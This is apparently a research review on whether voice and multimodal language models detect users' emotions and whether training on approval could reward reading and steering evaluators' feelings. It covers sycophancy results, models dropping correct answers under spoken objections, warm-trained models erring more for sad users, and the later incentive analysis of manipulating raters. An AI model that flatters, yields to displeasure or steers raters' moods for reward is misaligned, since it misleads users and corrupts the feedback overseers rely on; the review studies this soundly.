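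In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated words from tone more carefully. They collected existing recordings of four kinds: neutral sentences spoken with emotion, sentences whose words and tone agree, sarcastic remarks whose words and tone conflict, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. Six models then chose an emotion from a list. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best overall, alongside the scores expected from guessing at random and from always choosing the most common label.

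| Recording | Sound only | Sound and transcript | Random guess | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9% | 41.7% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Words and tone agree | 37.6% | 40.2% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Words and tone conflict | 36.9% | 42.6% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7% | – | 12.5% | 32.6% |

The neutral sentences are the cleanest test of tone, and the model did clearly better than chance on them, so it was extracting some information from the voice. Where words and tone agreed, however, the model scored 38.8% from the transcript alone, and the recording added almost nothing. On sarcasm, it barely beat always giving the most common answer, and on laughs and sighs it did much worse than that. Adding a transcript could also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 34.0% to 19.8% on the neutral sentences when it had the text as well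 as the audio.

Other tests in which words and tone conflict give similar results. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) used synthetic speech to compare language models with human listeners and with a system that analyses only the sound. The language models relied mainly on what the sentence meant. According to Bartelds and colleagues, they did so even when they were instructed to ignore the words. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) compared eight approaches, including the audio encoders of two Qwen models, and found that accuracy dropped when words and tone disagreed. One of its examples is a soldier who records a loving last message to his parents in a terrified voice.

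Acted speech is the one striking exception. The eight-label speech task in EmoBench-M uses recordings of actors repeating the same neutral sentences with different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 72.1% right with picture and sound, Qwen2-Audio got 71.7% with sound alone, and GPT-5.2 got 59.4% with the picture but without sound, where chance is 12.5%. Models can therefore infer a good deal from a face or a voice when the expression is strong and typical, as acted expressions tend to be.

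Reliance on words limits the risk less than it may seem to, because annoyed evaluators often say they are annoyed, and the assistant can detect this without hearing their tone of voice. Live sound and video would add most with evaluators who stay polite while losing patience, since their words don't match their feelings, but on present evidence models handle these cases worst.

### Detecting a tone and acting on it

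A model may also detect a speaker's tone but ignore it. Bartelds and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on four commercial systems that take in speech directly: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. They synthesised a few sentences, each in two tones of voice. One caller said everything was fine, either calmly or while crying. Another authorised a bank transfer in a calm or frightened voice, and a third agreed to volunteer, either sincerely or sarcastically.

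Three of the four systems reliably told the deliveries apart when asked only whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes in 20 attempts at each clip. A language model with only the text almost never gave these answers, so the systems must have used the sound. The fourth system, the smaller Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, judged the calm and the frightened customer equally frightened.

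The same systems then played the agent in a full phone call, and in 59 of the 60 calls with an emotional delivery, their decisions followed the caller's words rather than tone of voice. They hung up on the crying caller, released the frightened customer's money and signed up the sarcastic volunteer. When instructed not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded under pressure, the systems escalated 15 of 20 frightened calls and still approved 16 of 20 calm ones. A similar instruction hardly helped the crying caller.

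The detection results matter more for the second premise than the decisions do. At least some current systems have information about the speaker's emotion, and a different instruction is enough to make it affect their decisions. Training that rewarded decisions based on tone might have the same effect. But the cues were strong enough that five human listeners recognised every emotional clip, and crying is much easier to detect than mild irritation.

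A model's own account of what it detected is poor evidence of whether it used the speaker's voice or the words. Bartelds and colleagues also had speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, and asked four systems to name the accent. Three of them mostly named the country in the passage, and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recordings. An assistant that says a user "sounds tense" may likewise be relying on the user's words.

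### What the makers of voice assistants want

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird et al., July 2026), a paper from the voice technology company Hume AI, says that a capable voice agent should take account of urgency, hesitation and feeling when it decides how to respond. In the paper's example, a customer says "yes" to an important action while sounding reluctant or afraid. The agent should notice the mismatch before going ahead, which most people would consider good service.

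Their benchmark also scores agents on whether they calm an urgent caller and leave a hostile one satisfied, so it treats a change in the caller's feelings as part of good performance. The callers are recordings and paid listeners score the agent afterwards, which means an agent can't raise its score by influencing the scorer's mood. If a company instead trained an agent on the satisfaction of live callers, the same goal would reward the agent for steering the feelings of the people who rate it.

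Products do not yet meet this ambition consistently. Ayllon and colleagues tested 15 voice systems with a recording and with only its transcript, and had listeners rate the replies from 1 to 5. In ten scripted scenarios, ten systems scored higher with the sound and five scored lower. In nine scenarios that were more natural, four scored higher and ten scored lower. The effect of the sound changed direction for nine systems between the two sets. GPT Realtime 2 gained a steady 0.17 points from the sound, while the three Gemini systems showed almost no difference.

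Part of this variation must be noise, because five of the 15 systems were pipelines built from separate components, most of which would have reduced the recording to text. One such pipeline still narrowly came first in a test of how appropriately systems replied to ambiguous tones of voice. Apparently, a careful reply to the words alone can satisfy listeners about as well as one that takes the tone into account.

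### Looking for the user's emotion inside the model

A model's answers may not reflect every cue present in its internal activity, so researchers can use a probe to look for a cue directly. They record the model's activity at one stage as it processes a clip, then train a small classifier to predict the speaker's emotion, or another property of the voice, from that activity. If the classifier succeeds on new clips, the information is present at that stage.

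Bartelds and colleagues summarise similar work by Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), which found that models joining an audio encoder to a language model lose vocal detail in two places. The encoder discards much of it in its later layers, and the language model then doesn't use what remains. The second loss is consistent with the phone calls above, in which systems could identify fear and still approve the transfer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this loss may occur because most such models began as text-only language models and were trained on audio later, so they may still rely more on words.

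The two losses affect the risk differently. If the encoder has discarded a detail, rewarding the model for using it cannot bring it back unless training also changes the encoder. But later training could teach the language model to use detail that it currently ignores. A developer could therefore learn more about how exposed a particular assistant is from a probe than from a benchmark score.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but a separate experiment has to establish that the model uses it, for example by altering the internal activity and checking whether the reply changes. A language model also needs some representation of anger to write about an angry character or understand a complaint, so finding one does not mean that the model is tracking how the user feels. A convincing test would hold the words constant, vary only the user's voice or face, and look for a difference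 that persists until the model composes its reply.

### Why most warnings would be wrong

Accuracy on a benchmark with equal numbers of each emotion can be a bad guide to live use, where strong feelings are uncommon. Suppose users are frustrated in 10% of their turns, and a detector catches 70% of those turns but wrongly flags 20% of the others. In 1,000 turns, it would correctly flag 70 of the 100 frustrated turns and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so only 28% of its 250 flags would be right.

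In general, if b is the share of frustrated turns, h the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of other turns that it wrongly flags, then

P(frustrated, given a flag) = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The false-alarm rate matters most when frustration is rare. Cutting it from 20% to 5% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 28% to 61%, while catching every frustrated turn without reducing false alarms would raise that share only to 36%. Benchmarks that report a single accuracy figure do not include the false-alarm rate, so readers cannot use them to determine how trustworthy a flag would be.

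Flags that are mostly wrong can still be useful to a learner, as with the scowls in the earlier example. Only 30 of the 750 unflagged turns (4%) involve frustration, so frustration is seven times as likely in a flagged turn.

Evidence can also build up over a conversation. If the user stays either frustrated or calm throughout and the detector's errors are independent, two flags in a row raise the probability that the user is frustrated to 58%, and three raise it to 83%. But real errors are seldom independent, since someone with a naturally harsh voice may set off the detector every time.

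## Predicting a rating from a reaction

A model can use a sigh or a frown to predict a low score without identifying the feeling behind it. Poor results on emotion benchmarks therefore don't settle the third premise, that feelings help predict approval beyond what the question and answer reveal.

Predicting approval also has a clearer correct answer than naming emotions, because a score is what the evaluator clicked. A system that predicts scores can use reactions that aren't on any list of emotions, and it can disregard smiles if they don't help predict scores in its setting. Several research groups have built such systems, mostly to get a cheap source of feedback.

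### From faces to rewards in a taxi game

The EMPATHIC framework of Cui and colleagues predicts rewards from people's facial reactions without first labeling an emotion. A neural network first learns to connect reactions with rewards in a task where the researchers know the rewards. An agent then uses the network's estimates to learn a task.

For the first stage, 17 people each watched three episodes of a game in which a simulated taxi drove around a grid. Picking up a passenger earned 6 points, hitting a roadblock lost 1 and hitting a parked car lost 5. The participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so participants had many good and bad events to react to.

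Software measured facial muscle movements and head position in every video frame. The network received a short stretch of these measurements for each event and estimated which of the three rewards had just occurred. It had no information about the game, so it could not infer the reward from what the taxi did.

Six of the researchers first tried a similar task themselves. They watched the participants' faces next to a version of the game with disguised objects, then ranked the three objects from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0, they averaged 0.21, and only one of the six did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on episodes outside its training data, although these showed the same 17 people.

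Ten new people then watched a taxi that updated its estimate of the rewards from their reactions and drove accordingly. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking of the objects that leads to the best driving. Part of the mapping also carried over to a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers pooled the reactions of 14 earlier participants, the resulting ranking of eight arm movements scored 0.70 on the same scale.

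An agent can therefore learn from faces alone, though this one had to learn little more than the order of three objects. Gestures around the 1-point and 5-point losses looked much alike, so faces were better evidence of whether an event was bad than of how bad it was. Frowns tended to accompany bad events and nods good ones. Smiles were common but had little relation to whether an event was good or bad, so a system that counted every smile as approval would have made mistakes.

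### Predicting key presses at a museum

The taxi study predicted events in a game. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) came closer to predicting a person's approval. They used TAMER, a method in which an agent learns from a person who presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of *Super Mario Bros*, and the team kept data from 498 of them.

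The study had four groups of visitors. The researchers told one group that their facial expressions would help train the character, although only their key presses did. A second group saw a leaderboard with the scores of friends or relatives who were training their own characters in the same room. The third group had both conditions, and the fourth had neither.

A neural network predicted whether each of about 207,000 key presses was positive or negative from two seconds of video, starting one second before the press. The researchers always tested it on people who were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 66% for visitors who were not told to use their faces and had no leaderboard, 70% for those only told to use their faces, 73% for those who only had a leaderboard, and 78% for those with both. Random guessing was right 50% or 51% of the time.

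The 66% figure is the best guide to ordinary evaluators, because nobody had asked that group to make faces or compete. The gain from competition alone suggests that faces become more informative when people care about the result. None of these figures is strictly a forecast, because half of each video clip came after the key press.

Li and colleagues tested learning from predicted feedback only by replaying recorded sessions. They replaced every key press with the network's prediction and retrained the character. In three groups, this worked only a little better than random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, the character reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 with perfect predictions. Both results were poor, since finishing a level is worth 100 points. The replay also kept the timing of the real key presses, so the network didn't have to detect whether a smile was related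 to the game.

### Training generative models on reactions

Researchers have also used facial expressions to train models that produce drawings and text. In *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), seven people in a pilot study rated 30 computer-generated sketches while software measured their expressions. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with sadness (−0.41) and concentration (−0.58). Concentration, which the usual lists of emotions omit, predicted the rating as well as contentment did. Its correlation with the rating might well be positive for a lawyer reading a careful answer about a contract.

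The team then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches and trained the generator to produce drawings that its reaction model predicted people would like. Other people preferred the new sketches to the old ones in 2,843 of 4,613 choices, or 62%. Jaques and colleagues also describe misleading smiles. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble.

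Two later projects applied the idea to a language model, Meta's Llama 2. Both used video calls between pairs of people, who talked for half an hour on average and then rated how positive they had felt. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, trained a reward model to divide this final rating among the individual remarks, giving a larger share to those after which the listener's face looked positive. Crowd workers who judged the resulting chatbot's replies chose it as one they would talk to again in 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the original Llama 2. Training on the facial signal alone gave 26%, and on the final rating alone 11%.

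*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used another language model to divide up the final score. One version used only the transcript, and the other also used written descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze and facial expression, so comparing them shows roughly what the cues add. On the main test set, workers would talk again to the chatbot trained with the cues in 21% of cases and to the one trained with the transcript alone in 20%. On a set of emotional-support conversations, the figures were 40% and 31%. Training on facial expression alone gave 9% on the main set, below the original model's 16%.

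Each project trained its models only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The language model that divided the score received that score as an input, so the experiment does not measure how well a face predicts a score. Both chatbots learned from a reward model that took only text, so they could learn what tends to please listeners but not how to respond to a particular listener's face.

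### Gaze, mouse movements and brain signals

Some reactions reveal a preference before the evaluator states it. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 people made 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images, a task similar to the comparisons used to train reward models. In the last second before the key press, their gaze shifted towards the image they were about to choose. A classifier predicted their choice with 76% accuracy using only where they looked last, and with 68% accuracy using the rest of the gaze data. How often people looked back and forth between the images distinguished confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer.

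The most direct test with language models is *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Online workers asked two language models questions, read the answers side by side and said which they preferred, while a website tracked their mouse and estimated their gaze through a webcam. Reward models that had only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, while a classifier with mouse and gaze data reached 64%. This comparison tests the third premise because it measures how much the reaction adds to the question and answer.

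The 64% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, which apparently included the comparisons they later tested on. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. Mouse measurements mattered more than eye measurements, partly because people have to scroll through a long answer to read it.

The team then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models and had GPT-4.1 mini score the models' answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that used the mouse but not gaze improved it by 0.35, and adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' own stated choices improved the score by only 0.11. One reason may be that the predictions included a confidence level that the training method could use, while the stated choices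 did not.

An earlier project, *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), reports that gaze features improve reward models by more than 10%. But a program generated the gaze data from the text, so the data contained nothing about the person who gave the rating. The improvement is therefore not evidence that raters' own reactions reveal their preferences.

Brain signals gave the highest accuracy. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp while they judged generated images as satisfying or not. The best classifier was right 81% of the time, using about two seconds of signal that ended before the person pressed a button to give their judgment. The team excluded doubtful cases, where a person judged the same image differently on a second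 look. The system used the classifier's output to decide whether to revise an image, not to train the image model.

| Study | Signal | Judgement | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, neither condition | Face | Positive or negative key press | 66% | 50% (random) |
| Li and colleagues, both conditions | Face | Positive or negative key press | 78% | 51% (random) |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Gaze, without the last glance | Choice between images | 68% | 50% (random) |
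| Chang and colleagues | Gaze and mouse | Choice between answers | 64% | 55% (text only) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Brain activity | Satisfied or unsatisfied with an image | 81% | about 50% (random) |

Gaze and mouse movements mainly reflect attention. Someone may linger on an answer because it is interesting, confusing or just long. These two studies show that evaluators' behaviour reveals their judgements, but not necessarily that their emotions do. The difference hardly matters for a model trained on approval, because either kind of signal would improve its predictions.

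### Whether a bad mood lowers the score

All these predictions concern reactions to the thing being judged, but evaluators also arrive already in a mood. Psychologists call it "feelings as information" when people consult their current feelings to judge something, and people who do this may mistake an existing mood for a response to the thing itself. If raters make this mistake, a tired voice at the start of a session will predict low scores before the assistant has said anything.

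The effect of a rater's mood depends on the form of the feedback. Suppose a bad mood lowers every score by one point. A rater who would have given two answers 4 and 3 gives them 3 and 2 instead, and still prefers the first. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a shift that is the same for both cancels out. Single ratings can still change. If the rater gives a thumbs-up to any answer they score at least 3, both answers get one on a good day, but only the first does on a bad day. Mood can also affect comparisons if it changes what people like, for example by making a joke more irritating.

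Evidence from people who give feedback to machines is limited. Jaques and colleagues found that people's expressions showed slightly more sadness (a correlation of 0.25 with the number of sketches already seen) and slightly less concentration (−0.16) as they viewed more sketches. The same frown may therefore mean different things early and late in a session. In the museum study, visitors pressed the feedback keys far less often after the early part of training, which is consistent with fatigue. Neither result shows that tired people judge more harshly. If they do, an assistant could predict harsher ratings from the length of the conversation, without a camera.

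### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments recorded raters' voices or faces while they scored a language assistant. The closest were Chang and colleagues' study, which had real ratings of language models but no record of expressions, and the video calls, which had voices and faces but ratings of other people. It is still unclear how much a rater's live voice or face would add to a forecast of an assistant's score.

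Timing is another difficulty. The studies mostly used a person's reaction to something to predict their rating of that same thing. This is enough for a developer who wants to compute a reward from reactions, but an assistant that adapts its answer needs the cue before the answer is finished. In a conversation, a frown at one reply would have to predict the rating of the next.

A suitable experiment would record raters on live calls and have them score every reply. Researchers would predict each score from the conversation up to and including that reply, then check how much the prediction improves when they add the rater's voice and face from before the reply began. They would need to test the predictions on raters outside the training data, and to ask raters about their mood before the call to help tell whether a low score reflected that mood or a poor reply.

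## Whether assistants answer differently when the evaluator's mood changes

Some assistants respond differently when only the speaker's tone of voice changes, but most of the measured effects are small or depend on instructions about how to handle the tone. Users' stated feelings can have larger effects, at least on models trained to be warm. The users in these experiments were not rating the assistant, so the results concern users' feelings in general rather than evaluators' in particular.

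### How a paired test works

In a paired test, researchers prepare two recordings of the same sentence, for example one calm and one upset, and compare the assistant's replies. Because the words are identical, a consistent difference in the replies has to come from the sound. A single pair proves little, since language models usually generate text partly at random and can reply differently to the same recording. Researchers need many sentences, and they should also run the calm version twice to measure how much the replies vary when the recording stays the same.

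If the replies do not differ, the model may have missed the tone, or detected it and ignored it. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities for a speaker's age and gender. They test each model with speech and with a transcript, each with and without a written label describing the speaker. Most of the eight models adapted poorly to the voice alone, although they could often identify the speaker's age or gender. They adapted much better with the label. The same four conditions would work for emotion.

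### Role-play with angry, sad and happy users

*RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice models can stay in an assigned role through a long conversation. The benchmark has 310 roles, with about 22 scripted user turns per conversation. A language model checks the replies against criteria for interaction with the user, consistency with the persona, and safety. Its judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 312 checks.

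The team synthesised the user's lines in four tones for one voice model, PersonaPlex. The table gives the percentage of criteria that PersonaPlex's replies met.

| User's tone | Interaction | Persona | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.9 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Angry | 33.2 | 56.0 | 36.5 |
| Sad | 29.6 | 50.4 | 36.3 |
| Happy | 33.8 | 54.6 | 39.0 |

The gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring tones was 4.2 points for interaction, 5.6 for persona and 4.5 for safety. Upset users did not consistently get worse replies. Angry speech produced the best persona score, and neutral speech produced the worst safety score.

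This is weak evidence of an effect. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the highest of four scores will exceed the lowest even if tone makes no difference. If each score had a standard error of 1.5 points (an invented figure), chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3 points. PersonaPlex also scored lowest of the nine systems in the study on all three measures, so better models may behave differently.

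### Decisions that should depend on tone

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports a much larger test, run in September 2026 with 28 voice systems and 183 scenarios. In each scenario, the caller's words stay the same but the right action depends on the sound. In one, a caller in debt offers forty dollars and says it is all they have until Friday. The agent should take the payment if the caller is calm and start a hardship review if they are sobbing.

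A system can get many of these calls right from the words alone. Mangla therefore compared each system's score on the recordings with its score on the exact transcripts, and subtracted the same difference for a cascade, whose language model receives only a transcription:

gain from sound = (system with audio − system with transcript) − (cascade with audio − cascade with transcript)

Suppose a system chooses correctly in 50% of calls with audio and 35% with the transcript, while the cascade scores 34% and 33%. Audio raises the system's score by 15 points and the cascade's by 1, so the gain is 14 points. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 had a gain reliably above zero, including only one of the seven live voice agents tested.

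On emotional calls, the four leading systems gained 33 points when the scenario included a rule about the caller's emotional state. Without such a rule, their average gain was zero (confidence interval −11 to +11 points). An ordinary rating session is unlikely to include a rule about the rater's tone, so these systems would probably make little use of that tone unless training had taught them to.

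When the leading systems had correctly identified panic, gasping or grief in a separate question, they took the routine action in only 6% of calls, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. An evaluator who is losing patience is usually closer to these quieter states.

Mangla's test gives credit only for appropriate changes, so a system would get no credit for responding erratically to emotion. Tam and Chen (2025) looked for changes that should not happen in *MedVoiceBias*. They gave six models 170 medical cases in several synthetic voices and asked whether the patient needed surgery. Two models gave significantly different answers depending on the style of speech. DeSTA2.5 recommended surgery in 92.5% of cases with a sad voice and 84.7% with a happy one. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended it in 1.8% of cases with a happy voice and between 0.3% and 0.8% with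 the others.

The other four models may have been consistent only because they could not recognise the speaker's expression. DeSTA2.5 identified it correctly 40.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 17%. Better perception could therefore make this kind of bias more common.

### Agreement with wrong claims

An assistant might give up a correct answer to get a good rating from an annoyed user. *Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SYAUDIO, a benchmark that measures how readily audio models do this under pressure. It contains 4,319 multiple-choice questions about sounds, arithmetic and moral judgements. In most of the tests, the model answers once, the user objects or suggests another answer, and the model answers again. The main score is the percentage of correct first answers that the model changes.

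Stronger objections generally changed more answers. On a set of difficult audio questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned 5.0% of its correct answers when the user wondered whether there was a better one, and 15.3% when the user strongly rejected the answer. These objections conveyed displeasure through their wording.

Speech itself also raised the score. Three models averaged 14.1% when both the question and the objection were in text, about 18.5% when only one was spoken, and 41.5% when both were spoken. Yao and colleagues suggest that models retain the evidence in a spoken question less reliably and treat a spoken objection as a stronger signal. The score counts every abandoned correct answer, including random changes, but when the user had suggested a particular answer, most changes in most of the reported cases were to that answer.

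None of these tests varied the emotion in the voice. The closest was a test of speaking speed, which tends to rise when people are agitated. Yao and colleagues played the objections to two models at half, normal and one and a half times normal speed. Slowing the speech lowered the percentage of abandoned answers by 4.8 points on average, and speeding it up raised it by 1.7 points. Across the 48 combinations of model, question set and type of pressure, the change was in the expected direction in 83% for slower speech and 81% for faster speech.

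Across all the results, the correlation between speed and abandoned answers was 0.12, which is not statistically significant. Comparisons within each combination of model and question set did find significant differences, because they removed the large differences between combinations. The effect is weak, and a change of speed alone doesn't necessarily convey emotion.

Background noise had no consistent effect. The team added café chatter or forest sounds to the questions at three volumes, and the percentage of abandoned answers rose in some conditions and fell in others. On moral questions, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 11 of its 48 correct answers (22.9%) with the quietest café noise and 3 (6.3%) with the loudest. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

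### When users say they are sad

The clearest evidence that a user's feelings can affect an assistant's accuracy comes from text. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a caring, informal style without changing the facts, then trained each model on the rewrites. They compared each trained model with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

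In some tests, the question came with a statement of the user's feelings, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Unlike a paired test of vocal emotion, this changes the words, so even a text-only assistant receives the cue.

Warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the original models on questions with no added statement, and 11.9 points more when the user expressed sadness. Statements of anger or happiness did not significantly change the gap. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives figures for each model. The table shows these as error rates.

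| Model | Original, no emotion | Original, user sad | Warm, no emotion | Warm, user sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.3% | 28.9% | 29.5% | 41.9% |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% | 21.5% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | 18.3% | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3% | 18.4% | 27.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 11.6% |

Sadness hardly affected the original models. Three of the warm models made many more errors when the user was sad, while the warm versions of Mistral-Small and GPT-4o made slightly fewer, so the average hides a large difference between models. The added sentence probably did more than distract the models, since warm Qwen-32B's error rate stayed at about 26% when the sentence expressed happiness or said that little was at stake.

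Sadness also made some warm models more likely to accept a user's mistake. When the user suggested a wrong answer, warm Qwen-32B was wrong 34.3% of the time without an emotional statement and 50.7% with a sad one. For warm GPT-4o, the error rate rose only from 17.4% to 17.7%.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the extra errors came from something about the warm style rather than further training in general. The experiment shows that a change in style can make a model's accuracy depend on how the user feels. It did not reward models for approval, so we need separate evidence to know whether training on approval has a similar effect.

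### Manner and substance

Two replies may differ only in manner. If a user sounds upset, an assistant might apologise, use gentler words or keep its answer short while making the same claims. A change of substance alters what the assistant asserts, recommends or does. The surgery recommendations and the wrong answers above are changes of substance, as are PersonaPlex's safety failures if they involved harmful advice.

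*EchoMind* (2025) mainly tests the manner of a model's responses. It gave 12 speech models neutral scripts in different vocal styles and found that even the best struggled to respond with suitable empathy to highly expressive voices. A low score doesn't show whether the facts in a model's answers would change.

Training a model to respond to emotion can affect both the manner and the substance of its answers. *ParaBridge* (2026), a method for getting speech models to act on vocal cues, sometimes made them comment on the user's feelings when there was no reason to. It also made them refuse too many requests.

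Researchers can score different aspects of a reply separately. For *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a study of accent and gender, a language model rated each reply's helpfulness, formality and condescension on separate scales, without information about the speaker's voice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a false claim from praising the user. It tests only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, so that ordinary ignorance isn't counted as an attempt to please.

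Omissions are harder to classify. An assistant reviewing a frustrated programmer's code might describe two of the three bugs kindly and leave out the third. Every sentence would be true, but the programmer would think the code had fewer bugs than it does. To detect such omissions, researchers could decide before the test which points a complete answer should contain, then count how many appear in each reply. The count would not show whether an omission was manipulative.

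The warmth study suggests that style and substance are hard to separate in training. GPT-4o was told to change only the style of the training replies, yet the models trained on them made more factual errors.

### Other explanations for a difference

Emotional speech can be harder to transcribe, so a change in the answer may come from misheard words. In Tam and Chen's recordings, speech-recognition software got 5.1% of the words wrong in the happy voices and 7.8% in the whispered ones. Small errors can greatly change a model's answers. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when given the original text, but in only 14.8% when given an automatic transcript. A careful test therefore also gives the model the transcript of each emotional recording. If the answers to the transcripts differ by the same amount, tone is not the cause.

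Nearly all the voices in these experiments were synthetic. Synthetic speech makes it easy to keep the words the same, but the generator may exaggerate an emotion, fail to produce it, or add distortions that a model responds to instead. Yao and colleagues had three people record 100 of their arithmetic questions. Qwen2-Audio abandoned between 66.5% and 73.1% of its correct answers with these recordings, compared to 70.2% with the synthetic voice. The similar rates are reassuring about synthetic speech in general, but the speakers did not vary their emotion.

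No person had rated 247 of Mangla's 309 scored clips, and the AI judge that approved them agreed with human listeners on only a third of a sample of 61. Some callers who were meant to sound distressed may not have sounded that way, which would make the systems seem less responsive than they are. Gemini 3.7 Flash also responded to tone in recordings of Mangla's own voice, which supports the main result.

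Recordings of actors avoid the distortions of synthetic speech but can still exaggerate emotion. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), which used such recordings, found that an intervention to make models rely less on the words worked when the models gave open-ended answers, but not when they chose from a list. A multiple-choice test may therefore miss effects that would appear in conversation.

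### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose an assistant agrees with a false claim in 20% of conversations when the user sounds calm and in 26% when the user sounds upset. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if tone has no effect. With separate conversations in the two conditions, the number they need in each is approximately

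n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1924) / 0.0036, or about 770 conversations per condition. Detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 2,900 per condition, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

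Asking the same questions in both tones can considerably reduce the testing needed. The analysis then depends on the questions where the outcome changes between tones. If the assistant switches from disagreeing to agreeing on 8% of questions when the voice is upset, and from agreeing to disagreeing on 2%, agreement still rises by 6 points, but about 215 questions, each asked twice, are enough to detect the rise.

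Comparing happy, angry and sad speech with neutral speech gives researchers three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to compensate raises the number of separate conversations needed in each condition from 770 to about 1,025. Asking every question in ten voices also raises the number, because some questions are easier to get wrong whoever asks them, so the ten results are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between conversations about the same question, each condition would need about 1,460 conversations instead of the original 770.

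## Why training can reward reading and steering an evaluator

The fourth premise is that replies that use an evaluator's feelings earn more reward in training than replies that ignore them. Research on incentives offers a precise way to check whether a training setup meets this premise. The premise doesn't require the model to want approval or understand feelings, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common regardless of what produced it.

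### Observing a feeling and changing it

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study decision-makers. Each diagram has nodes for the decision, the quantity to be maximised, and other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into the decision means that the decision-maker observes the variable at the arrow's start. Here, the decision is the assistant's answer, and the quantity to be maximised is the reward, which is 1 if the evaluator approves and 0 otherwise.

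The evaluator's affect before the answer produces a cue, such as a strained voice. If the assistant receives the sound, an arrow runs from the cue to the answer. The answer affects approval directly, because evaluators judge its content, and it also changes how they feel by the time they give their judgement. The diagram therefore contains three chains:

- starting affect → cue → answer → approval
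- starting affect → later affect → approval
- answer → later affect → approval

A variable has value of information if observing it before the decision raises the highest expected reward the decision-maker can reach. This requires the variable to provide information about the reward that the other observations do not, which restates the third premise.

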